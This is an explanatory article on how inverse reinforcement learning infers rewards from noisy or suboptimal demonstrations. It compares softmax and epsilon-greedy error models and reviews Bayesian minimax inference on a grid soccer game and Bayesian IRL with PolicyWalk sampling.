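# How inverse reinforcement learning copes with noisy and suboptimal demonstrations: Bayesian, decentralised and adversarial methods compared

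## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes about the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a record of an agent's behaviour to infer the reward function that the agent appears to pursue. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or move. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting from a reward function and searching for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000) formally introduced the IRL problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, both to let machines acquire skills from examples and to find out what natural systems are optimising.

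Inverse reinforcement learning is useful because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. A driver balances safety against speed and smoothness, and an engineer's formula for that balance will probably miss something. Imitation learning avoids the formula by copying the driver's actions directly. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) distinguish learning "how" an expert solves a task from learning "why" the expert acts that way. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the "why" as a reward function, which can be used to train a new policy when conditions change. That policy may even outperform the expert.

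Inferring a demonstrator's goal from its behaviour requires an assumption about how well the behaviour served that goal. A chess player who loses a queen either blundered or gave it up deliberately, and the move alone doesn't show which. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator never makes mistakes. Ng and Russell assumed this, and so did much of the later work, including work on two-player games, where the assumption is hardest to believe.

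### The inverse problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of taking each action. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

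The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return from following the policy from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An action is optimal in a state if no other action there has a higher Q when the best possible policy is followed afterwards, and an optimal policy takes only optimal actions.

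Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the inverse problem as finding a reward as close as possible to the unknown reward R that gave rise to an observed policy. In practice, the observer sees only demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. Researchers call whoever produced them the expert, whether or not they acted well.

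A behavioural model links the policy to the reward by assuming how an agent with reward R would act. Skalse and Abate find that most IRL algorithms assume the agent acts optimally, chooses by a softmax rule, or maximises return plus a bonus for randomness.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

If the reward is zero in every state, every policy has a return of zero and is therefore optimal, including the demonstrated one. A reward of zero therefore fits any behaviour, and so does any other constant reward.

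More data of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity about the reward. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), note that no single experiment can show that an agent's reward is not constant. They also explain why an algorithm shouldn't try to recognise the zero reward. An agent with nothing to gain may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with a real goal. An algorithm guaranteed to answer "zero" for the first agent must then give the wrong answer for the second. Their definition of success requires a correct answer only when the true reward is not constant.

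Leaving constants aside, plenty of ambiguity remains. Neither doubling every reward nor potential shaping changes any preference between policies. Potential shaping takes any function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each step's reward. Over a whole run these additions cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(starting state), which no policy can influence. The shaped rewards can therefore look quite different from the originals and still rank all policies identically.

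How much an observer can learn depends on the behavioural model, and a demonstrator who errs exactly as the model predicts is more informative than a perfect one. Skalse and Abate prove that complete knowledge of the optimal actions determines which policies are optimal but, except in tiny environments, not how the remaining policies rank. If the agent follows a softmax rule, its policy does determine the whole ranking, because how often it makes each mistake depends on how bad the mistake is.

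That ranking holds only for the environment in which the demonstrations took place. Skalse and Abate show that, for all three standard models, the inferred reward may not produce the right optimal policies if the transition probabilities differ even slightly. This limits the argument that a reward, unlike a copied policy, carries over to new conditions. For agents whose objective includes a bonus for randomness, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, narrows down what the reward can be.

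### Four ways of falling short

"Suboptimal" covers several kinds of behaviour, and a method that copes with one may fail on another.

Random slips are errors with no pattern, made when the demonstrator knows the right action but takes a different one. They average out because, with enough recordings, the intended action is the most frequent one in each state.

Averaging over demonstrations can reinforce mistakes that come from limited skill. A weak Go player misjudges the same position the same way every time, so the worse move may be the most common one in the record for that position.

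Systematic bias also repeats itself, but it shifts choices in the same direction across many situations. Most IRL algorithms assume that the demonstrator discounts by a constant factor per step. Skalse and Abate cite a large behavioural literature in which people discount hyperbolically, steeply at first and more gradually later. Suppose someone divides a reward by one plus the number of days they must wait. Offered 10 today or 15 tomorrow, they compare 10 with 7.5 and take the 10. If both rewards are delayed by a further 30 days, they prefer the 15. No constant discount factor produces both choices, so an observer who assumes one has to invent a difference in reward to explain the switch. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error about the discount factor can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. People are also sensitive to risk in ways that the standard models leave out.

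Skalse and Abate recount a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann about learning the demonstrator's bias and reward together. A learner that infers both from a single stream of behaviour, and prefers the pair that is simplest overall, can always arrive at a degenerate solution. Separating preference from error therefore requires something beyond the data.

Pooling good and bad demonstrators can hide the difference between them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis define "the expert" as one or more agents taken together, and most datasets treat their contributors the same way. Suppose half the recordings come from people who err 2% of the time and half from people who err 38% of the time. The pooled error rate is 20%, the same as for one mediocre demonstrator, but half the recordings are much more accurate than that, and a method can give them more weight if it can identify them.

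### Softmax errors and epsilon-greedy errors

The softmax or Boltzmann choice model is the most common formula for an imperfect agent. The probability of taking action a in state s is

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / T) / Σ exp(Q(s, b) / T),

where the sum runs over all actions b available in s, and Q is the value of an action when optimal play follows it. T is the temperature. As T approaches zero the agent becomes optimal, and as T grows its choices approach a coin toss. (Skalse and Abate write the formula with β = 1/T, so a high β in their notation means few errors.)

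Under this model, the agent often makes errors that lose little reward but rarely makes ones that lose a lot. With two actions and a temperature of 1, for example, it picks the worse action about 48% of the time if that action earns 0.1 less reward than the better one, and less than 1% of the time if it earns 5 less.

Epsilon-greedy noise instead replaces the intended action with another with probability epsilon, however much reward that loses. At epsilon = 0.1, the agent errs 10% of the time in both of the cases just given. Wang and Klabjan (2018) produced imperfect demonstrations this way in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, turning a player's intended move 90 degrees to one side with a fixed probability. This kind of noise models accidental slips reasonably well but misjudgements poorly.

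Skalse and Abate analyse what an observer can infer from a wrong model of the demonstrator, given a single agent and unlimited data. An observer who assumes softmax errors still identifies the right optimal actions as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often. An epsilon-greedy demonstrator meets this condition when epsilon is small, ignoring ties between actions. The observer also recovers the full ranking of policies if only the softmax temperature is wrong, since that just rescales the reward, but not if the model is wrong in any other way. Assuming that the demonstrator is optimal is the least robust choice, because it tolerates no misspecification.

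The third standard model, maximum causal entropy, also produces softmax choices, but its agent takes its own future randomness into account. Skalse and Abate's example is a traveller who chooses a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because that route is faster only if nothing goes wrong. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021) reviews how IRL for several agents dealt with noise, biases and heuristics, and identifies extensions of maximum-entropy IRL as the main approach.

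### An illustration with two squares

In a hypothetical example, a demonstrator repeatedly chooses between two squares, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and takes the worse one 10% of the time. An observer tries to infer these values from the choices in three ways.

(a) The observer assumes that every action played was optimal. The demonstrator played both actions, so each square must be worth at least as much as the other, which makes their rewards equal. A single slip is therefore enough to force the constant reward again. Longer recordings make a slip more likely, and the chance of seeing none in twenty choices is only about 12%. Some methods for games solve a quadratic program built mainly on constraints of this kind.

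(b) The observer assumes a softmax choice with temperature 1, so the ratio of the two choice probabilities is the exponential of the difference in reward. The observed ratio is 0.9 to 0.1, or 9, so the estimated difference is ln 9, about 2.2. If the demonstrator errs 20% of the time, the ratio is 4 and the estimated difference is ln 4, about 1.4. The better square still has the higher estimated reward, but by a smaller margin. Neither estimate equals the true difference of 1, because the observer assumed a temperature of 1 without evidence from the data.

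(c) The observer fixes the difference in value between the two squares at 1 and asks only which square is the good one. For each answer, the observer computes the performance gap, which is the difference in return between the best play and the demonstrated play. If the first square is worth 1, the best play returns 1 and the demonstrated play returns 0.9, so the gap is 0.1. If the second square is worth 1, the demonstrated play returns only 0.1, so the gap is 0.9. The first answer is correct and has the smaller gap.

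| Share of worse choices | (a) Difference in reward | (b) Difference in reward | (c) Gap, right order | (c) Gap, wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Both (b) and (c) give the right order until errors pass 50%, and the wrong order after that. Version (c) needs no model of the errors, but it doesn't estimate the size of the difference, which the observer sets by hand. The observer has to fix that size, because setting it to zero would make the gap vanish for any behaviour. Wang and Klabjan, whose method minimises a performance gap in a game, add a penalty term to their objective for this reason.

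A second pair of squares shows a weakness of (b). Suppose they are worth 10 and 0, and the demonstrator is epsilon-greedy with the same 10% error rate. The softmax estimate is ln 9 for both pairs. It ranks the squares correctly within each pair, but the true ratio of ten to one between the pairs has become one to one. An agent that later had to choose between the better squares of the two pairs would be indifferent.

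### When the return depends on someone else

A stochastic game, or Markov game, extends the Markov decision process to several players, in which the next state and the rewards depend on all the players' actions. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. A policy's return in such a game depends on the opponent, so "the policy with the highest return" is defined only for a given opponent.

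The standard repair is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Write v(f, g) for the first player's expected return when the players use policies f and g. A pair (F, G) is an equilibrium of a zero-sum game if, from every state and for all alternatives f and g,

v(F, g) ≥ v(F, G) ≥ v(f, G).

The left-hand inequality means that the second player can't push the first player's return below v(F, G) by abandoning G, and the right-hand one means that the first player can't raise it by abandoning F. Each is then a minimax policy, which secures the best result its player can guarantee against the most damaging opponent. Such a pair always exists in these games if players may randomise. There can be several pairs, but Wang and Klabjan point out that they all give the same value, so an observer can compare demonstrated play with equilibrium play without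 specifying which equilibrium.

In *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014), Lin, Beling and Cogill define "optimal" as the minimax pair. Their model also assumes that each player knows the other's rewards perfectly. Wang and Klabjan object that hardly anyone believes Go players or sports teams find and play an equilibrium, and that the equilibrium assumption becomes less accurate as games become more complicated.

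A method for games also needs a standard of optimal play before it can measure how far a demonstrator fell short, a difficulty separate from the demonstrator's skill. In rock-paper-scissors against someone who always plays rock, the best response, meaning the policy that does best against that fixed opponent, is always paper. The equilibrium policy is to play each of the three a third of the time, which on average wins nothing against this opponent. Given the same recording of a demonstrator who always plays paper, an observer who expects best responses will call it perfect play, while one who expects equilibrium play will call it a serious error, since an opponent who noticed could switch to scissors. Decentralised methods, which hold the opponent's observed policy fixed, use the best response as their standard.

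Randomness is also ambiguous in games, because a player may vary its moves on purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every move an equilibrium player uses is equally good against the equilibrium opponent. Version (a) of the two-square example applies the same reasoning to a slip, treating both actions as equally good because the demonstrator played both. That inference is correct if the demonstrator mixed its actions deliberately but not if it made a mistake, and an observer can't always distinguish the two from action frequencies alone.

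Some researchers have relaxed the equilibrium assumption. Bergerson's review lists successful generalisations of Nash equilibrium, including the correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through a shared signal, and a logistic equilibrium, in which each player responds to the others with softmax-like errors. These models of behaviour treat some imperfection as normal play, but a demonstrator can depart from them too.

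The word "adversarial" has two meanings in this literature, although both kinds of method borrow from generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. Wang and Klabjan use the word for training against an opponent. One policy improves by small steps while an opposing policy keeps learning the best response to it, until the first policy is close to equilibrium. This pushes the first policy towards the strongest play under a given reward. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the adversary is a discriminator rather than another player in the game. The discriminator is a classifier trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrations, and the learner is trained to make it misclassify. This pushes the learner's policy towards the demonstrations, including their errors.

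### Measuring success

Wang and Klabjan judged their results in three ways, and each of them can mislead.

Correlation with the true reward compares the inferred and true rewards state by state. It is rightly unaffected by scale, which doesn't change behaviour, but it is affected by potential shaping, so a reward that ranks every policy correctly can still correlate poorly with the true one. Numerical distance between rewards would be worse because, as Skalse and Abate point out, a reward and its negative are close together if both are small enough, even though they rank all policies in opposite order. Their own distance measure first removes shaping and scale, and a small value guarantees that optimising the inferred reward loses little true reward.

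The return of the policy trained on the recovered reward, scored under the true reward, is closer to what a user cares about but is weaker evidence about the recovered reward itself. Wang and Klabjan mention work by Finn and colleagues in which the algorithm sometimes failed to recover the reward but still produced a valid policy. In a game, the score also depends on the opponent, and a policy that does well against a weak opponent may do very badly against one that plays the best response to it.

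A policy's distance from an equilibrium policy is measured by comparing their action probabilities directly, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions p and q over actions, this is Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)), which is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. Because a game may have several equilibria of equal value, a policy can be far from the reference policy and still be just as good.

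All three measures require the true reward or an equilibrium computed from it, so researchers can apply them only in games whose rewards they wrote themselves. Recordings of real players come with no true reward to check against.

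## Bayesian inference when both players are assumed optimal: grid soccer

In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) assume that the players in a two-player zero-sum game are in equilibrium, following a minimax pair of policies in every state.

Their Bayesian method starts from a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that represents what the observer believes before seeing any play. It multiplies the prior by a likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour if a given reward were the true one. The product, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, is the posterior, and the method returns the reward at which the posterior is highest.

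The observer in this model knows both players' complete policies, including the probability of every action in every state, rather than just a recording of their play. Under a given reward, a pair of policies has likelihood 1 if it is minimax and 0 otherwise. (A reward may have several minimax pairs. Lin and colleagues consider sharing the probability among them, but then assume that every reward of interest has only one.) The observed policies can therefore only rule rewards out, and the relative probabilities of the remaining rewards depend entirely on the prior.

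The prior over the reward vector r is Gaussian. The observer supplies its mean μ, a best guess at each entry of r, and its covariance matrix Σ, which describes how uncertain each guess is and how the entries are correlated. Since the game is zero-sum, one vector covers both players' rewards.

### From minimax play to a quadratic program

The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function, so finding the most probable reward means solving

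minimise ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

over all rewards that make the observed policies minimax. Lin and colleagues prove that, when rewards depend only on the state, this condition is equivalent to two sets of linear inequalities, one per player:

(G − G(A=i)) (I − γG)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action i of player A,

(G − G(B=j)) (I − γG)⁻¹ r ≤ 0 for every action j of player B.

G is a matrix whose entry in row s and column t is the probability that play moves from state s to state t when both players follow their observed policies. G(A=i) is the same matrix when A takes action i in every state and B keeps to its observed policy, and G(B=j) is defined likewise for B taking action j. I is the identity matrix. The inverse (I − γG)⁻¹ equals I + γG + γ²G² + …, so each of its rows gives the expected number of visits to every state from one starting state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying it by r gives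 V, the value of each state to A under the observed policies.

The first set of inequalities then simplifies to GV ≥ G(A=i)V. From every state, A's observed policy must lead to next states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any single action would lead to. The current state's reward drops out because A receives it whichever action A takes. The second set requires that B, who wants V to be low, can't lower it by switching to a single action.

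The result is a convex quadratic program, so any local optimum a solver finds is also a global one. A longer version handles rewards that depend on actions. It has the same objective and one set of inequalities per player, but r has an entry for every combination of a state and the two players' actions.

Constant rewards also satisfy all these inequalities, because they fit any behaviour. The program does not enforce the assumption that the minimax pair is unique, so only the prior keeps the solution from being a constant reward. If μ were zero, the program would return a reward of zero for any observed play.

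### The soccer game

Lin and colleagues tried the method on a simplified soccer game. Two players, A and B, move on a grid of 4 rows and 5 columns, with squares numbered 1 to 20 row by row. The players' positions and which of them has the ball give 20 × 20 × 2 = 800 states. In each turn, both players simultaneously move one square north, south, east or west, or stand still. If they land on the same square, the ball goes to the other player with probability 0.6. A scores by carrying the ball to square 6 or 11 in the left column, and B by carrying it to square 10 or 15 in the right column. After a goal, the players return to their starting squares and one of them gets the ball at random. The discount factor is 0.9. With five actions per player, the program has 8,000 inequalities for 800 unknown rewards.

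In a more complex version, the player with the ball can shoot from any square. The chance of scoring is 1 on the goal squares and falls in steps to 0 in the far corners. The observer has to infer these chances as well as the location of the goals, and the reward vector grows to as many as 28,800 entries.

The three prior means for this version represent different amounts of knowledge about soccer. The weak mean gives A 0.8 points in every state where A has the ball and −0.8 where B has it, so the observer knows only that possession is good. The median mean gives A 1 point for having the ball anywhere in the left column, −1 when B has it anywhere in the right column, and half a point for any shot A takes, so the observer also knows which end each player attacks. The strong mean narrows each column to the two goal squares but still values every shot at half a point.

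The structured covariance also encodes the beliefs that a shot's success depends only on the shooter's square and that, in any given state, all actions other than shooting earn the same reward. Lin and colleagues express these beliefs by assigning a correlation of exactly 1 to rewards that should be equal. Such a matrix has no inverse, which the program requires, so they add 0.0001 to each diagonal entry. The prior then penalises a difference between two such rewards 10,000 times as heavily as it would with the identity matrix, the weak alternative, which treats all rewards as unrelated.

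### How much the prior contributes

Lin and colleagues evaluated the inferred rewards for each of the six priors in two ways. They calculated the root-mean-square error in the inferred shot probabilities, and they simulated games between a player using a minimax policy computed from the inferred rewards and an opponent using one computed from the true rewards. They ran 10,000 games and left out ties. The win rates below are the first player's, for an exchange probability of 0.4 rather than the 0.6 of the observed game. Evenly matched players would each win 50%.

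| Prior mean | Covariance | Error in shot probabilities | Games won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Identity | 0.4535 | 0% |
| Median | Identity | 0.2169 | 37.62% |
| Strong | Identity | 0.2058 | 37.63% |
| Weak | Structured | 0.0671 | 49.58% |
| Median | Structured | 0.0387 | 49.70% |
| Strong | Structured | 0.0259 | 49.16% |

All six cases used the same flawless play as observations, so the differences come entirely from the prior. Knowing which rewards are equal helped more than knowing roughly how large they are. With the structured covariance, even the weakest mean produced a player as good as one that knew the true rewards. But an inferred reward can also produce a player that does worse than one moving at random. With the weak mean and no structure, the player never won, whereas the random player won 22.78% of its games against the same opponent.

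Perfect play also hides information. When Lin and colleagues lowered the exchange probability of the observed game, the inferred shot probabilities became less accurate. At an exchange probability of 0.2, a player has at least about a 41% chance of dribbling to the goal, so it never shoots from squares where a shot succeeds 30% or 10% of the time. The observer learns that those shots are worse than dribbling but not how much worse, so the estimates of their success rates depend on the prior within that range.

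### The contest with single-agent inference

An observer who already knows B's policy could treat B as part of the environment and apply ordinary IRL to A alone. Lin, Beling and Cogill tested whether this was enough in *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*. Their single-agent method has the same kind of Gaussian prior and the same all-or-nothing likelihood, but it keeps only A's inequalities. It infers a reward for each of A's actions, averaged over B's observed actions.

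They then compared the inferred rewards in games between two players. Player A used the rewards from the single-agent method and player B those from the two-player method, and each computed a minimax policy as if its own rewards were the true ones. They ran 5,000 games per setting, all with the structured covariance. The table gives B's share of wins, again excluding ties.

| Prior mean | Exchange probability 0 | Exchange probability 0.6 | Exchange probability 1 |
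| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Median | 77.13% | 63.23% | 62.30% |
| Strong | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two-player method did better than the single-agent method in every comparison, including when the exchange probability was 0.6, the value for which the observed policies were minimax. Lin and colleagues speculate that the single-agent method does badly because it can't fully capture the equilibrium. They don't explain why the single-agent method did better with the median mean than with the strong mean, which was more accurate.

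Judging by a later rerun that counted ties, the 100% figures probably mean that the single-agent player never won, not that it lost every game. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended the approach to games in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss, and replayed the soccer contest. They assumed an adversarial equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which neither player is hurt if the other changes its policy. With the structured covariance, the weak mean and an exchange probability of 0.4, their method beat the single-agent method in 25.10% of games and tied the rest. With the median mean, it won 28.50% and lost 10.12%.

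Both methods assume optimal play, and both were given demonstrations of optimal play. The comparison is good evidence for modelling the opponent as a player, but it does not test how either method handles suboptimal demonstrations.

### What one slip does to the program

The inequalities imply that every action A ever plays in a state must be exactly as good as the best action there. They require A's observed policy to do at least as well as each single action. But the value of a mixed policy is an average of the values of its actions, and an average can't exceed its largest term, so the policy can only match the best action if it never plays a worse one.

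Suppose A has the ball on square 7, next to the goal on square 6. Moving west leads to a state worth 1, and moving north leads to one worth 0.6. A moves west 90% of the time and slips north the other 10%, so the observed policy averages 0.96. The program requires at least 1, the value of always moving west, so the true reward fails and receives a likelihood of zero. Every reward that passes makes the two moves equally good, which is the same false conclusion that the strict observer drew in the two-square example.

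The true reward is excluded however rarely A slips. At a rate of 1% the average is 0.996, which is still below 1, so the true reward is ruled out just as it is at 40%. If A never moved north, the program would only require that north be no better than west. Once the probability of north is above zero, the program requires north to be exactly as good as west.

Slips that can replace any action in any state do far more damage. All five of a player's actions must then be equally good in every state, which imposes up to 6,400 equations on the 800 unknowns of the state-only game. Constant rewards satisfy these equations, but few others do, if any. With the weak mean and the identity covariance, the nearest constant is the average of the prior mean's values. Half of these are 0.8 and half are −0.8, so the program would return zero in every state. It would also give no warning, because constant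 rewards ensure that a solution exists.

The prior can't bring back a reward that the likelihood has excluded, even if the prior mean is exactly the true reward, because any prior probability multiplied by zero is zero. The prior still determines which of the remaining rewards the program returns, and when slips occur in only a few states, a good mean may keep most of the inferred reward close to the truth. The structured covariance is less clearly helpful. It heavily penalises changing the reward for a shot in a single state but only lightly penalises changing it in all linked states together, so a slip in one state can alter the inferred reward in many others. Avoiding the exclusion requires a likelihood that allows for errors.

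### Policies estimated from data

If the observer had to estimate the players' policies from a recording, sampling error could exclude the true rules even when both players are perfect. Suppose they play rock-paper-scissors at equilibrium, and in the recording B happens to choose rock 34% of the time and the other two moves 33% each. Against those frequencies, paper earns A 0.01 per round, rock earns nothing and scissors loses 0.01. A played all three, so the program requires them to be equally good. They aren't under the true rules, so those rules have zero likelihood.

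Lin and colleagues recognise this problem in their conclusion. When optimal behaviour is deterministic, a finite recording can show the policy exactly, but equilibrium policies often involve randomness, and no finite recording gives the exact probabilities. They suggest that future work treat the policies as hidden variables connecting the rewards to the observed actions. In their own experiments they computed the policies by solving the game, so they never tested the method on players' mistakes or sampling error. Wang and Klabjan later ran a neural version of the method on deliberately flawed play.

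The original group comes closest to testing robustness in its general-sum extension. Lin and colleagues keep the all-or-nothing likelihood there for three of their five assumptions about the players' behaviour. For the other two, a correlated equilibrium and a Nash equilibrium that each maximise the players' combined return, they replace the Bayesian estimate with a linear program, but still impose the equilibrium conditions as hard constraints.

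They tested the Nash version on a small grid game with 72 states, in which two agents each try to reach their own goal. To test the effect of missing observations, they picked states at random and filled in both players' policies there with uniformly random moves. The constraints treat these policies no differently from those of players who really do move at random in those states.

The error in the inferred rewards, measured after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, was zero with the correct policies. It rose to 0.0521 when the policies in one state were replaced, 0.0614 with five states, 0.1155 with ten and 0.1168 with fifteen. Altering one state out of 72 therefore caused almost half as much error as altering fifteen, which is consistent with a constraint that any deviation violates. A decentralised method that infers one player's reward at a time had an error of 0.104 on the same game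 with the correct policies, and the equilibrium method's error was higher than this once ten states were altered.

This is weak evidence about noisy demonstrators because it comes from one small game, the errors occur in at most a fifth of the states, and nobody played the game with the resulting rewards. Lin and colleagues attribute their strong results on the grid games partly to noise-free actions, to observed policies that were exactly the equilibrium in question, and to strong prior information. They place noisy observations outside the scope of their work.

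## Bayesian inference with a model of the demonstrator's errors

A slip doesn't rule out the true reward if the likelihood gives slips a small probability instead of none. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposed such a likelihood for a single demonstrator, based on the softmax choice model. In the soccer example, moving west led to a state worth 1 and moving north to one worth 0.6, and the player slipped north 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1/6, and ignoring the other moves, the model gives that slip a probability of about 10% under the true reward. The player's record therefore supports the true reward under this likelihood, although it ruled that reward out under the all-or-nothing one.

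### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The observer has a record of choices, each consisting of a state sᵢ and the action aᵢ that the demonstrator took there. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise its total reward and that its policy doesn't change over time. Given the reward, the choices are then independent of one another, and the likelihood of the whole record is a product of softmax probabilities:

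P(record | R) = ∏ᵢ [ exp(α Q\*(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σ exp(α Q\*(sᵢ, b)) ],

where Q\* is the value of an action under reward R when optimal play follows, and α is one divided by the temperature. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior P(R) and rescaling gives the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly exclude a demonstrator that explores by an epsilon-greedy rule.

The derivation combines the denominators into a single constant, although they depend on R. An implementation has to keep them, because without them the likelihood would be highest for the reward function that gives every state the maximum value, whatever the demonstrator did.

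The prior can be uniform between two limits if the observer knows nothing about the reward. A Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero suits problems where most states carry little reward, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends suits problems with a few valuable goals. If the prior is Laplace and the data consist of a complete, optimal policy, the most probable reward is the one Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns.

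### Sampling, with a planning problem at each step

The posterior has no simple formula, because computing Q\* for a given reward requires finding the optimal policy under that reward. Ramachandran and Amir therefore sample from the posterior with PolicyWalk, a random walk over a grid of reward vectors that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

1. Start at a random reward R and compute its optimal policy.
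2. Pick a neighbouring reward at random and evaluate the current policy under it.
3. If some action now beats the policy's choice, compute the new optimal policy, starting from the old one.
4. Move to the new reward with probability min(1, posterior of the new reward / posterior of the old one), and otherwise stay. Return to step 2.

Small steps keep the computation manageable because the optimal policy usually changes little or not at all between neighbouring reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, for a uniform prior and N states, the walk gets within ε of the posterior in a number of steps proportional to N² log(1/ε).

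That guarantee requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. Ramachandran and Amir argue that this is hardly a restriction, because rescaling all rewards afterwards leaves the optimal policies unchanged. But if α stays fixed, smaller rewards mean smaller differences in Q\*, so in a large problem the assumed demonstrator acts almost at random. Raising α to compensate makes the proven bound grow exponentially with N.

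Later samplers need less computation per step. Computing optimal values from a reward requires planning, but the reverse is simple, because the reward for an action is its Q\* minus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over next states. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this to make each step much simpler than in PolicyWalk. Its sampler scales better than PolicyWalk on problems with discrete states and also handles continuous ones. The simpler computation also makes gradients easy to obtain, so the sampler can move towards more probable rewards instead of trying neighbouring ones at random.

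### What a posterior adds when the data are noisy

A single best estimate does not show how strong the evidence for it is. Suppose the demonstrator in the earlier example of two squares has a known temperature of 1, and the prior over the difference in reward is flat. If the demonstrator chooses the first square 12 times and the second 8 times, the most probable difference is ln 1.5, about 0.4 in favour of the first. The posterior still gives an 18% probability that the second square is better. With 120 choices against 80, the best estimate is the same, but that probability falls to about 0.2%. With 18 against 2, it is about 0.004%.

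Good demonstrations can also leave the posterior wide. If all 20 choices go to the first square, it clearly has the higher reward, but a reward difference of 10 fits the choices about as well as a difference of 100, so only the prior limits how large the estimated difference can be.

An agent can take this uncertainty into account when it acts. Ramachandran and Amir show that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward. This is because a fixed policy's return is linear in the rewards, so averaging the returns over the posterior gives the same result as averaging the rewards first. Suppose a square that the demonstrator rarely visited has an 80% chance of being worth 1 and a 20% chance of being worth −10. Planning with the most probable reward, 1, favours entering the square, whereas planning with the mean, −1.2, favours avoiding it.

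Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. One had learned by trial and error but stopped short of the optimal policy, and the other planned slightly fewer steps ahead than the task required. For both, the Bayesian method recovered more accurate rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less return. Neither demonstrator's errors follow the softmax formula exactly, so the likelihood evidently tolerates some mismatch. But both demonstrators were close to optimal, and the experiment included no random slips or strong biases.

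### Two choices with different stakes

The posterior covers uncertainty about the reward but not about the error model. The epsilon-greedy demonstrator from the two-square illustration picks the wrong square 10% of the time, whether that square's reward is lower by 1 or by 10. An observer who assumes a softmax with temperature 1 infers a difference of ln 9, about 2.2, in both cases.

More data make this worse. After 1,000 observations of each choice, the posterior for each cost is centred on 2.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, which leaves almost no probability for either true value. An agent that trusted this result would accept one error with a true cost of 10 to avoid two with a true cost of 1 each.

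Adjusting the temperature doesn't help. The observer could set it so that the estimated reward loss from the minor error is 1, but the estimate for the serious error would then also be 1. At that temperature, a softmax demonstrator would make an error that loses 10 units of reward only about once in 3.5 billion choices.

An observer who correctly assumed epsilon-greedy errors would not recover the stakes either. Under that model, the likelihood depends on which action is better but not on how much better it is, so the posterior over the stakes is the same as the prior. The correct model would at least keep the observer from becoming confident about them.

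Now suppose a bias makes the demonstrator err 60% of the time at the low-stakes choice and still 10% of the time at the high-stakes one. The softmax estimate for the low-stakes choice becomes ln(0.4/0.6), about −0.4, so the observer infers that the demonstrator prefers the worse option. After 200 observations of that choice, the posterior probability of this reversed order is about 99.8%.

### Which errors are harmless

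Whether a wrong error model matters depends on what the observer wants to know. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask when the inferred reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the true one, and when it ranks all policies in the same order. They prove that the condition given earlier for the softmax model, that the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often, is necessary as well as sufficient for inferring the right optimal policies. A demonstrator can meet this condition while taking the best action less than half the time. With five actions, for example, it could take the best one 24% of the time and each of the others 19% of the time.

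The epsilon-greedy demonstrator in the two-stakes example passes, and the biased one fails. A maximum causal entropy agent can also fail, because it may take a suboptimal action with high probability. Confusing two standard models that both produce softmax choices can therefore be enough to infer the wrong optimal policy.

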